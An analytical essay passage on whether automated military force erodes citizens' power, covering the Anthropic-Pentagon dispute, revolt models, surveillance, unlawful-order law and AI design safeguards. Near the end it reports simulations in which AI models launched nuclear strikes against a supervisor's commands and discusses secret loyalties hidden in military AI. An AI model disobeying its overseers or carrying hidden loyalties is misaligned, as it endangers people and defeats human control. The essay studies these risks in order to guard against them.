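In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In a supporting brief, seventeen former national security officials called the process a sham and warned that it could discourage other companies from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing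 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

As of late November 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, and Anthropic has kept its restrictions. The two sides disagree about what those restrictions are. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic also refuses to allow battlefield management and weapons development, which conflicts with RedState's account of what the company permits.

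### Who can set limits on military AI?

The Pentagon has a serious argument that doesn't depend on Anthropic having bad motives. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. An elected government that needed a company's permission to defend the country would have lost some of its effective control over force.

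But if the government can exclude any supplier that refuses, citizens lose a possible check on their rulers. One of the uses Anthropic refused was mass surveillance of Americans. Legislators would be better placed than a company to set that limit. But "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does, and only if somebody can enforce the law against the government. Davidson had the same worry about military machines that simply obey.

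The dispute only partly supports the claim that governments will stay above AI companies. The government excluded Anthropic without using force, and the company says this cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the government didn't get Claude without the two restrictions, as it had first demanded, and it didn't cripple the company. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Each side could walk away because the Pentagon could buy from other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers.

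Other suppliers may not accept every use either. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon may object less to such limits than to a company deciding for itself when they apply and training its model to enforce them. OpenAI has said companies should inform these decisions but not make them alone.

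The government's position would be much weaker if one company were far ahead of the others. A government would find it much harder to give up the only model that could protect its networks than one that three rivals could match. The former officials noted that the Pentagon was still interested in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, while it was excluding the company.

### Can someone coerce a country without soldiers?

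In *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, the law professor Rosa Brooks (2025) argues that people who worry about control of the armed forces may be focusing on the wrong institution. America's founders divided authority over the military between the president and Congress because almost no one outside it could coerce people on a large scale. Brooks thinks this is no longer true. In 2021, for example, criminals who hacked Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages across much of the eastern United States. She also discusses AI-generated disinformation, though deceiving voters isn't quite the same as coercing them, and she concedes that disinformation's effect on elections is hard to measure.

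Her best example for the "guns" objection is the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which Trump created in January 2025 and put under Elon Musk. A small team of computer specialists took control of payroll, personnel and data systems across the federal government. Within weeks they had used these systems, with help from AI tools, to put thousands of employees on leave without needing soldiers, who could have refused.

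Force still mattered when people resisted. In March 2025, staff at the US Institute of Peace, a body funded by Congress, tried to keep DOGE out of their building, and DOGE got in with the help of Washington's police. DOGE's power also came from a president with legal authority over most of the agencies. Brooks's example shows that a ruler can do a lot before he needs anyone to use a gun, but it doesn't show that guns have become irrelevant.

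Musk's satellite company, SpaceX, is a harder case for governments. Brooks points out that the US Army and Navy rely on its Starlink network, and that Musk declined to provide the service in Crimea for a planned Ukrainian attack. In June 2025, after Musk and Trump fell out, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk said SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then backed down within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded they couldn't cancel most of them because the Pentagon and NASA depended on the work.

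The government commanded the same armed forces in both disputes, but it could replace Claude within months and had no quick replacement for SpaceX. A company whose AI ran most of an army's weapons might be harder to replace than either.

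## Could citizens still resist a state with automated forces?

SpaceX was fairly safe from an angry president because the government needed its rockets. Few citizens own anything a government needs that much. They have usually won concessions by refusing to work, taking up arms, or filling the streets until soldiers refused to shoot. As machines replace soldiers, fewer soldiers are left to refuse, so citizens have to rely more on what they can do themselves, such as striking or fighting.

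### When does a revolt pay?

People without votes can still influence a government that fears a revolution. In *Theory of Political Transitions*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson describe a country where a rich elite governs and the poor can threaten to overthrow it, especially in a crisis. The elite makes concessions to prevent a revolution. In his lecture slides *Institutional Change and Democratization* (2019), Acemoglu works out when the threat is credible.

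Let *θ* be the share of national income that goes to the rich, and *μ* the share of the economy that a revolt would permanently destroy. Without a revolt, everyone else lives on 1 − *θ*. After one, they share everything that is left, which is 1 − *μ*. They gain from revolting when 1 − *μ* is larger than 1 − *θ*, or equivalently when

*θ* > *μ*.

Suppose the rich receive 60 per cent of income and the majority live on the other 40 per cent. If a revolt would destroy 40 per cent of the economy, the majority would end up with the remaining 60 per cent, one and a half times what they had before, so the elite has reason to worry. If it would destroy 70 per cent, the majority would end up with 30 per cent and be poorer than before. The elite can then stay in power without sharing anything or repressing anyone.

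Concessions to a crowd, like promises to soldiers in wartime, may not last once the danger has passed. In the example with *μ* at 40 per cent, a successful revolt would bring the majority an extra 20 per cent of the original national income every year. Suppose a dangerous crisis comes in one year out of ten, the elite pays only in those years, and people value next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's. To match what the majority would gain from a revolt, the elite would have to pay 0.2 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 138 per cent of national income, in every crisis year. It can't pay more than the country earns, so it has to offer something that is harder to take back, such as the vote. If crises came every other year, the elite could keep its power by paying 38 per cent in each crisis year.

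Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, which preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands.

If automation will permanently end the threat of revolt, citizens have a strong reason to demand lasting rights before it does. But in this version of the model, Acemoglu assumes that an elite can't take back the vote once it has granted it, which might not be true of an elite with automated forces.

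### How would automated forces change the calculation?

Automated forces could raise *μ* by making a revolt more destructive. Machines can keep fighting long after human troops would have given up or changed sides. A government that doesn't need a rebellious city's workers also loses less by shelling it. And rebels might capture power stations and factories but be unable to run them, because only the government's engineers have access to the AI systems that control them.

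AI would probably raise *θ* as well, since income that used to go to workers would go to the owners of machines. If the rich received 95 per cent of income, a revolt that destroyed 90 per cent of the economy would still double what everyone else had. Under the simple condition, an AI economy could therefore make revolt more attractive, unless the government taxed the rich and shared out the money.

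That conclusion depends on the assumption that every revolt succeeds. Let *p* be the chance of success, and *k* the share of national income that the majority would lose if the revolt failed. Revolt now pays when

*p*(*θ* − *μ*) > (1 − *p*)*k*.

With *θ* at 0.6, *μ* at 0.4 and *k* at 0.1, a revolt is worthwhile only if people have a better than one in three chance of winning. If automated forces cut that chance to one in twenty, the expected gain is 1 per cent of national income and the expected loss is 9.5 per cent. If a revolt would destroy 40 per cent of the economy, even people who had only 5 per cent of income, and risked losing all of it, would do better not to revolt at those odds. Automated forces therefore probably protect a ruler mainly by making revolts fail, and less by making them destructive.

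The model also treats the majority as one person. Acemoglu assumes that rebels share the gains equally, which avoids the problem that people who stay at home can enjoy the new government without risking their lives. He does allow for difficulties in organising, by setting *μ* to 1 in ordinary years so that nobody revolts. But a person deciding whether to join a crowd cares about her own chance of dying, and machines that can identify and shoot individuals raise that chance.

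The inequality also omits soldiers, though *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, by Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, adds an army and with it the guardianship dilemma. People also revolt over religion, national independence or police cruelty, none of which *θ* includes. The inequality helps show what a threat depends on, but nobody could use it to predict an uprising.

### Violence, work and coordination

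Fernando Borretti (2026) proposes a broader rule in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*. A group has a say in how its state is run if, and only if, its members can coordinate and can either use violence or withhold essential work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered and poor to use this against their lords. Workers in industrial countries can coordinate because they live close together and can read, and they can shut down a port or a railway.

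He argues that AI could remove all of this. Machines would do the essential work and win the battles. A state could also assign the equivalent of a skilled intelligence analyst to watch every citizen, which would make it very hard to organise in secret. Full employment in jobs where customers prefer a human wouldn't give citizens leverage, because even a worldwide strike by podcasters or fitness instructors wouldn't interrupt essential work.

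Britain's coal miners lost much of their leverage within about ten years. Their strikes in the early 1970s caused power cuts, and in 1974 the prime minister, Edward Heath, put much of industry on a three-day week, called an election and lost. By the time most miners struck again in 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government had stockpiled coal and could burn more oil. The power stations kept running, partly because many miners in Nottinghamshire stayed at work, and after a year the strikers went back without a deal. They could no longer stop essential work and had failed to coordinate, as Borretti's rule would suggest, though they kept their votes.

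Borretti acknowledges that rich countries have moved most of their workers into services without becoming more authoritarian, which seems to contradict his argument. He answers that office workers benefit from the power of truck drivers and dockers, who can still paralyse a country. In France, for example, services make up about 80 per cent of the economy, but strikes in the rest can bring the country to a halt. He admits he doesn't much like this answer because it's hard to test. It implies that democracies could look healthy until AI replaced the last essential workers.

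Coordination makes the rule even harder to test. Many Iraqi households owned guns under Saddam Hussein, and Soviet workers did all the essential work, yet neither group had much say in government. Borretti explains the Soviet case by saying that surveillance and censorship stopped people from coordinating. That is plausible, but one could say the same about any armed or essential group that proved powerless. The rule would be more convincing if someone measured coordination separately from political power.

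He also thinks that if none of this happens, the most likely reason is inertia. The people who hold the jobs and the guns may not want chaos, and democracy could last a long time even if it is no longer necessary. Inertia is less reassuring than a real check, but voting rights survived the end of conscription, which suggests that the protection it offers isn't trivial.

### Does facial recognition prevent unrest?

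Some evidence on coordination comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether areas had less unrest after their police bought facial recognition (*AI-tocracy*, 2023). They used news reports to identify 9,267 local events between 2014 and 2020, and searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from facial recognition companies.

A direct comparison would have misled the researchers because police bought more of the technology after unrest, so a city might have many cameras because it had many protests. They instead used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which nobody controls. They used an algorithm to find which combinations of 18 weather measures and unrest elsewhere in China that day best predicted local unrest. Then they compared how much such weather raised unrest in places where police had bought a lot of AI and in places where police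 had bought little.

The effect of favourable weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller in places where police had one standard deviation more AI, which is a fairly large difference between places. It was at least 50% smaller where police had bought both more AI and more high-resolution cameras. Buying more cameras alone made no clear difference.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't have this effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect governments that are modern or well run. Still, AI wasn't assigned to cities at random, and the one-quarter figure in the basic analysis is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The result is stronger when differences in population are taken into account. News reports may also miss events, and only about a quarter of the events in the data were protests, while the rest were demands and threats, such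 as calls for a leader to resign.

Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new hires were desk officers. In Xinjiang, by contrast, the government hired huge numbers of police as it automated its lists of suspects. Elsewhere in China, AI may already be reducing the number of patrol officers who could sympathise with a crowd.

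The researchers don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and events after their study ended show the limits of AI surveillance. In November 2022, after a fire killed at least ten people in Ürümqi, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested against the country's Covid restrictions despite widespread police cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, although the spread of the virus and the cost of the policy also gave it reasons to. Police later used phone data and cameras to find participants. Surveillance thus made protesters easier to punish afterwards, which may discourage them from protesting again.

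Democracies are building similar tools. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including number-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, and the platform that flagged suspects in Xinjiang. In both democracies and autocracies, they found that police used data other agencies had collected for ordinary administration, and that staff ignored rules meant to keep humans in control. They chose systems with enough public information to study, so their findings can't be used to estimate how common these problems are. But an elected leader who wanted to stay in power illegally might already have a surveillance system to use.

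### Can robots hold territory against its people?

Surveillance matters less if people are angry enough to fight. One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that beating an army is easier than governing the people afterwards. Occupiers need residents to work, obey officials and stop planting bombs, and robots are no better than soldiers at persuading them. A government that shoots its own protesters can face the same problem. The commenter guesses, without citing a source, that governments lose such conflicts between 5 and 20 per cent of the time, which is a serious risk for any ruler.

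The opposing side replies that this applies only to a ruler who needs people's work and taxes, and that one who mainly wants minerals to build more robots has to guard the mines but can ignore everyone else. The commenter answers that no realistic number of robots could protect mines from a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or expel it. Another participant points out that the two sides agree about how such a conflict would work and mainly disagree about whether a ruler would be willing to go that far.

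Events in the Niger Delta support the commenter's point about mines. From 2006, militants who wanted a larger share of Nigeria's oil money blew up pipelines, kidnapped workers and attacked an oil facility about 120 kilometres offshore. They cut the country's oil production by roughly a quarter. In 2009 the government offered them an amnesty and monthly payments, and more than 20,000 people signed up. They were a tiny share of a population of about 150 million and couldn't have overthrown the government, but they could make its main source of income unreliable.

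But pipelines are unusually hard to guard because they run for thousands of kilometres, past villages and through creeks. A mine and a data centre inside one fence, with their own power station, would be much easier to defend. Most supply chains fall in between, because a robot factory needs parts from many places. So citizens could probably still commit sabotage for some time, even where they couldn't carry out a revolution.

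The commenter also overstates how many people a ruler would have to kill. In February 1982, Syria's army put down an Islamist uprising in Hama by destroying much of the city and killing thousands of people. The Assad family then faced no comparable uprising for almost thirty years. Its opponents still considered it illegitimate, but it didn't have to kill most Syrians because survivors knew what it was prepared to do. Fear can replace consent for a long time, although the Assads were eventually overthrown. Governments can also control people by besieging towns, taking hostages or paying informers.

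Some governments have been willing to do what the commenter describes, at least to a minority. In 2017 Myanmar's army burned villages and killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. The army needed soldiers who would take part, and decades of propaganda against the Rohingya helped it find them. Even a ruler with automated weapons would have to want to commit such atrocities, and most rulers probably wouldn't. They might also fear sanctions, foreign intervention or the reaction of their own supporters. Automation makes atrocities easier for rulers who are willing to commit them, so citizens' safety would depend more on who was in charge.

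### What happened to Myanmar's cheap drones?

Another commenter in the same discussion suggests that people's political position will depend on which weapon decides wars. Governments will need young engineers on their side if that weapon is a small drone that such an engineer can build and fly. If it is a company's most advanced AI model, a few executives and their staff will matter and most people won't. Myanmar's civil war is one of the best tests so far of what ordinary people can do with small drones.

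Resistance to Myanmar's February 2021 coup began with a strike by doctors, teachers, bank clerks and railway workers, who refused to work under the army. Banks ran short of cash and public hospitals barely functioned, but the generals stayed in power. They still had income from natural gas and troops who would fire on crowds. Thousands of young people then took up arms, often training with ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades.

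Many of Myanmar's resistance fighters started with hunting rifles and homemade guns. They soon learned to drop homemade bombs from commercial drones, including models made for spraying crops. In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies launched a large offensive in the north-east. It used drones to bomb army posts that had little defence against them, and many posts fell or surrendered. By August 2024 one member of the alliance had taken Lashio, a city where the army had a regional headquarters. Up to that point, events fitted Orwell's view that cheap weapons help ordinary people resist.

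The army adapted by buying large numbers of Chinese drones, forming its own drone units and jamming its opponents' drones. It also began enforcing a conscription law in 2024 to replace the men it had lost. During 2025 it retook several towns in the north-east. China, which wanted stability along its border, put heavy pressure on the ethnic armies to stop fighting, and in April 2025 the group that held Lashio handed it back. The army then held elections in stages between December 2025 and January 2026 without the country's most popular party, and the army's allies won easily. At the start of 2026 the army's opponents still held large parts of the country, including most of Rakhine State in the west.

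It's difficult to separate the effect of the Myanmar army's new drones from the effects of its jets, conscription and Chinese pressure. But the resistance clearly lost most of its early advantage in drones once the better-funded army started buying them too. The army was also vulnerable in some ways, because it was short of soldiers and many of them didn't want to fight. A state with plenty of automated weapons wouldn't have those problems, and if it had much better AI than its opponents, it could probably adapt in weeks instead of years.

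Five years of war have also shown that people with cheap weapons can hold territory that a government badly wants. This partly supports the view that citizens could still resist, but tens of thousands died and millions were driven from their homes. A great many people fought even though *μ*, in Acemoglu's terms, was very high.

### What if the state becomes too weak?

Weapons that let citizens resist a tyrant also let a gang resist an elected government. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider both dangers in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, using Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor in which people are free only while the state and society are strong enough to restrain each other. On either side of the corridor are a "despotic Leviathan" (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state), which society can't control, and an "absent Leviathan", which is too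 weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights.

AI could push a country towards despotism without any killing, by making it easy to enforce every rule. In 2022 Tesla had to recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as many human drivers do when nobody is coming. Police usually ignore this when people do it, but regulators could see that the software did it routinely. If a government applied rules about permits, noise and blocked pavements to protesters just as strictly, it could exhaust a movement with fines while it was still small.

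The opposite could happen if private groups adopted AI faster than the state did. Governments buy new technology slowly, have old computer systems and must follow rules that criminals ignore. Bullock and colleagues suggest that people could use AI to create false identities and financial arrangements too complicated for officials to follow, or to coordinate an insurgency. Large numbers of AI agents acting for their users might also make it hard for a government to know what was going on. Bullock and colleagues don't estimate which danger is more likely, and the answer may differ between countries, since a rich state that can buy millions of weapons has less to fear from a gang's drones than Haiti's government does.

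This second danger is a problem for the "guns" objection, because humans could keep control of force and still be unable to govern themselves. An elected parliament that couldn't send police into half the country's cities couldn't tax AI companies there or protect voters from local militias. Private weapons may deter a tyrant, but they don't automatically give power to the majority, since the best-armed group may represent very few people.

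A country can also face both dangers at once. In parts of Myanmar, the army can bomb a town from the air but can't police it, and residents pay taxes to whichever armed group controls the road.

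## Can law or design make automated forces refuse?

Citizens who can't defeat an automated force might still be safe if it refused to attack them. Human soldiers have sometimes protected crowds by refusing to attack, and lawyers, diplomats and AI developers have proposed ways to keep that protection or build a substitute. The oldest is the soldier's legal duty to refuse unlawful orders, which is much narrower than it sounds.

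### What does the law ask of a soldier?

In October 1956, Israeli border police received orders to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew, which began before villagers working in the fields could hear about it. Officers in several villages saved lives by deciding for themselves to let people come home, but at Kafr Qasim one platoon killed nearly 50 villagers. An Israeli court rejected the defence that the men had followed orders, and held that soldiers must disobey an order so plainly criminal that a "black flag" flies over it. But the court could act only after the killings, and all the convicted men were free by 1960.

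American law sets a similarly high bar for disobedience. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a guide for lawyers who help troops with doubtful orders, collects the rules. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, troops must refuse "clearly illegal" orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked people or kill prisoners. They don't have to check other orders for legal problems, and may presume an order is lawful unless they know otherwise. Someone who carries out an unlawful order has a defence in court unless he knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

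A soldier in doubt has good reason to obey. He is usually safe if he obeys an order that a court later finds unlawful, but he can go to prison if he refuses one that a military judge finds lawful. In wartime, the maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer is death. Refusing together is more effective than refusing alone, but it carries another risk. Soldiers who jointly refuse orders with the intent to override lawful military authority commit mutiny, which is also punishable by death. Jointly refusing an unlawful order isn't mutiny, but the soldiers may not find out whether a judge considers the order unlawful until their trial.

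Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, points out that American military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order and doesn't make obeying one a crime in itself, though the profession strongly expects officers to disobey. He imagines a drone operator who is ordered to kill suspected drug smugglers on a boat. The order comes through the chain of command, relates to a military mission and doesn't violate the operator's own rights, so he would find no reason to refuse it in the official explanation of a superior officer's orders. Yet Maurer reports that most expert commentators considered such strikes illegal.

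Ghiotto (2025) discusses Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical in which a president orders the navy's SEAL Team 6 to kill a political rival. The president could claim authority under the constitution or an act of Congress. Ghiotto argues that this claim would give the order a "gloss of lawfulness" that troops lack the tools to see through.

Maurer wants Congress to define unlawful orders, make it a crime to give one knowingly or recklessly, and add a duty to disobey them. Soldiers would then risk punishment for obeying as well as for disobeying, so a soldier in doubt would have a reason to ask a lawyer. Eugene Fidell, a military law expert and an editor of the sourcebook, argued in 2020 that the law was probably already as clear as it could be, given how varied military operations are. A better definition would help in some cases, but a president can pardon troops who follow his orders,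 which weakens any duty that relies on punishment.

Other reforms would protect people who refuse. According to *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), troops know that the chain of command that gave an order would also lead the prosecution of anyone who refused it. POGO proposes trying these cases outside the chain of command, as the military already does with sexual assault. This would lower *c*, defined earlier as the cost to a soldier of refusing alone, at least for soldiers with a good legal case.

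### A video about illegal orders

In the United States, describing this duty became risky. On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence agencies posted a video telling those now serving that they could refuse illegal orders. Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede* recounts that President Trump called this sedition, punishable by death. The following January, Defense Secretary Hegseth censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, and began proceedings that could have cut his rank and pension.

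The government has had little success in court. In February 2026 a grand jury declined to indict the legislators, and two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked Kelly's punishment as retaliation for protected speech (Cole, 2026, *Judge says Pete Hegseth is unlawfully retaliating against Sen. Mark Kelly*). At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer conceded that Kelly had never said to disobey lawful orders. The appeal was still pending in mid-September (RadarOnline, 2026, *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech*).

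Kelly's victory protects serving soldiers much less than retired ones. The government relied on a 1974 Supreme Court decision, *Parker v. Levy*, which upheld the prison sentence of an army doctor who had urged soldiers to disobey deployment orders during the Vietnam War. Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court thought the military's need for obedience justified limits on speech that would be unconstitutional elsewhere. Leon declined to extend those limits to retirees. A serving officer who gave his unit the same advice as Kelly about a particular operation would take a much greater risk.

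Ten days after the video, CNN and the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had ordered US forces to kill everyone on the first suspected drug boat they attacked, in September 2025. Hegseth denied it. The White House confirmed that an admiral had ordered a second strike, which killed two survivors of the first, but said the second strike was lawful. Maurer argues that US forces should have disobeyed any order to kill the shipwrecked crew. Such an order is close to the manual's example of a clearly illegal order, but the second strike went ahead.

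Troops can resolve doubts by asking a lawyer or a trusted superior, but a government can replace both. Hegseth dismissed the senior lawyers of the army and air force in February 2025, saying they might be "roadblocks". The head of the regional command responsible for the boat strikes, who had expressed reservations about them, retired early.

### Must a person approve the attack?

A duty to refuse does little good if no person receives the order. The Pentagon issued the main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. US officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible standard, and a commander who decides where and when to release a weapon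 may satisfy it even if software then picks the targets.

The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover police, immigration or intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon. A later defence secretary can rewrite it. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes within 30 days, but doesn't have to approve them.

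The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in published contract terms. Under those terms, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the directive requires human judgment, which can come well before an attack, so the ban may cover less than it seems to.

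Many governments want a stricter international rule. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. One difficulty has been agreeing on what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes. At the session covered in that report, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the chair's draft. An expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

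At the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the 128 parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, and any single party can block a decision (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)). A month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief called the conference's outcome a "significant achievement" (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)), while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

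The agreement is progress because states are now supposed to write an instrument, but the countries that blocked a binding one can do so again in 2028. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning landmines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began leaving it because they feared Russia.

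Even a strong treaty might do little for protesters. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but the convention applies to armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Chemical weapons law similarly prohibits tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it. A government could honour a ban abroad while using the same machines at home, unless the new treaty or the country's own laws also covered policing.

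A 2026 proposal would have each state insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces. Governments have a selfish reason to want this, because they can threaten or negotiate with a human commander, whereas a malfunctioning machine might start a war nobody wanted. States already make such demands in arms control. The closest existing agreement is the one between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons.

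Checking compliance with a rule requiring human control of weapons would be hard. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, list gradual disempowerment among the risks that arms control should address, but they warn that arms control methods aren't ready. They describe how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Nobody has an equivalent test for how an AI system will behave, and a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous after the inspectors had left. The rule also wouldn't protect citizens from a dictator who personally directed his drones, even though he would satisfy an adversary's demand for human control.

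### Training machines to follow the law

Developers could train automated forces to refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues make the fullest case for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, unlike "AI henchmen", which would serve a person regardless of the law. Older proposals tried to translate a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because modern AI systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They want the law to place duties directly on the agents, including duties from core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

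Machine refusal could improve on human refusal in some ways. A machine has no career or family to protect, so a ruler can't frighten it into obeying. It could check thousands of orders against statutes and court decisions in the time a soldier needs to find a lawyer. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow the law and refuse to take part in military coups, but no country seems to require this of its military AI.

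A law-following system would still have to determine whose interpretation of the law to accept, a problem Davidson and colleagues raised about presidents and courts. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids using the army to enforce civilian law unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. But the Insurrection Act lets a president use the armed forces whenever he "considers" that unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law in the ordinary way. A machine that followed both statutes would often have to accept the president's decision to send it into a city, though it might still refuse to shoot peaceful protesters there. If its developers made it presume that orders are lawful, as soldiers do, it would obey in most of the doubtful cases in which soldiers now obey.

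The legal check could also fail if the machine is given false information. If the same officials control the orders and the sensors, they could tell a drone that the people in a square are armed attackers. The drone might then carry out an unlawful attack even though it applied the law correctly to the information it had.

The law itself can also be the problem. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The government had arrested many opposition deputies, and stormtroopers filled the hall. A machine that checked only whether parliament had passed the act might have accepted it, and then treated Hitler's decrees as law. The *Blind Refusal* experiments suggest that some existing systems have a similar tendency. A better machine would also check whether the vote was free, but it would then be judging whether the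 government was legitimate.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic accepts some of that discretion in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave. The constitution notes that people seizing power illegitimately have historically needed "many human hands", including soldiers and officials. Anthropic fears that replacing soldiers and officials with AI could remove a check on such seizures, so it wants Claude to refuse to help with them, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

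Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by considering whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. It should consider the purpose of checks and balances even where the law doesn't require them. This approach would handle the Enabling Act better than a rule to obey statutes. The constitution also absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone try to seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or societal control.

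Claude may decline a task as a conscientious objector, but it isn't supposed to lie, sabotage the work, escape, or resist legitimate efforts to shut it down or retrain it. If somebody steals the model, it should stop helping and become passive. These limits protect people from an AI system that wrongly decides its makers are tyrants. But a ruler who took over the company that trains Claude might retrain the model until it agreed to help, which he couldn't do to an army.

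Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-access Claude models, so it doesn't guarantee that military models will refuse. Anthropic acknowledges that it also has specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution. In 2025 it introduced models for US national security customers and advertised that they refused less often when handling classified material. Those models may have many of the same limits, but outsiders can't infer that from the constitution. The constitution also doesn't apply to other companies' military systems.

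Written rules also don't ensure that a model follows them. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which AI models took catastrophic actions nobody had asked for, and in some cases launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. These were older models playing a role, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current military system would disobey. But a force that ignores an order not to fire is as dangerous as one that never refuses to fire. Davidson and colleagues argue that militaries shouldn't deploy AI systems until the systems are far more robust, because a single bad response could cause a catastrophe.

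### Dividing control

In addition to refusal, Davidson and colleagues want military command structures that prevent any single person from directing enough AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials in the ordinary hierarchy, or require approval from several senior officers, possibly with a judge able to veto them. The United States already has a similar rule for nuclear missiles, which take more than one crew member to launch. But the president alone can order a launch, so the rule protects much better against a rogue officer than against a rogue president.

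Requiring more approvals makes an unlawful order harder to carry out but can also block a lawful one. Suppose each of three officials independently approves an unlawful order with probability 0.6, like the three administrators in the earlier example, and approves a lawful one in time with probability 0.95.

| Approvals needed | Lawful order goes ahead | Unlawful order goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | More than 99.9% | 94% |
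| Any two | 99% | 65% |
| All three | 86% | 22% |

An army under missile attack couldn't accept a system that failed 14 per cent of the time, but a government deciding whether to send armed machines into its capital probably could. The government could therefore require more approvals for domestic use than for air defence. This rule would fail if a ruler appointed all three approving officials, because they would no longer decide independently.

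Davidson and colleagues also want militaries to use AI from several independent developers, to reduce the danger of secret loyalties. Whether this helps depends on how much of the force a plotter needs. Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its systems. With one supplier, there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole force is compromised. With three independent suppliers providing a third each, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, so a plotter who needs most of the force is much worse off. But the chance that at least a third of the force is compromised rises to 27 per cent. If a third is enough for a coup while the rest stays passive, using several suppliers makes a coup more likely.

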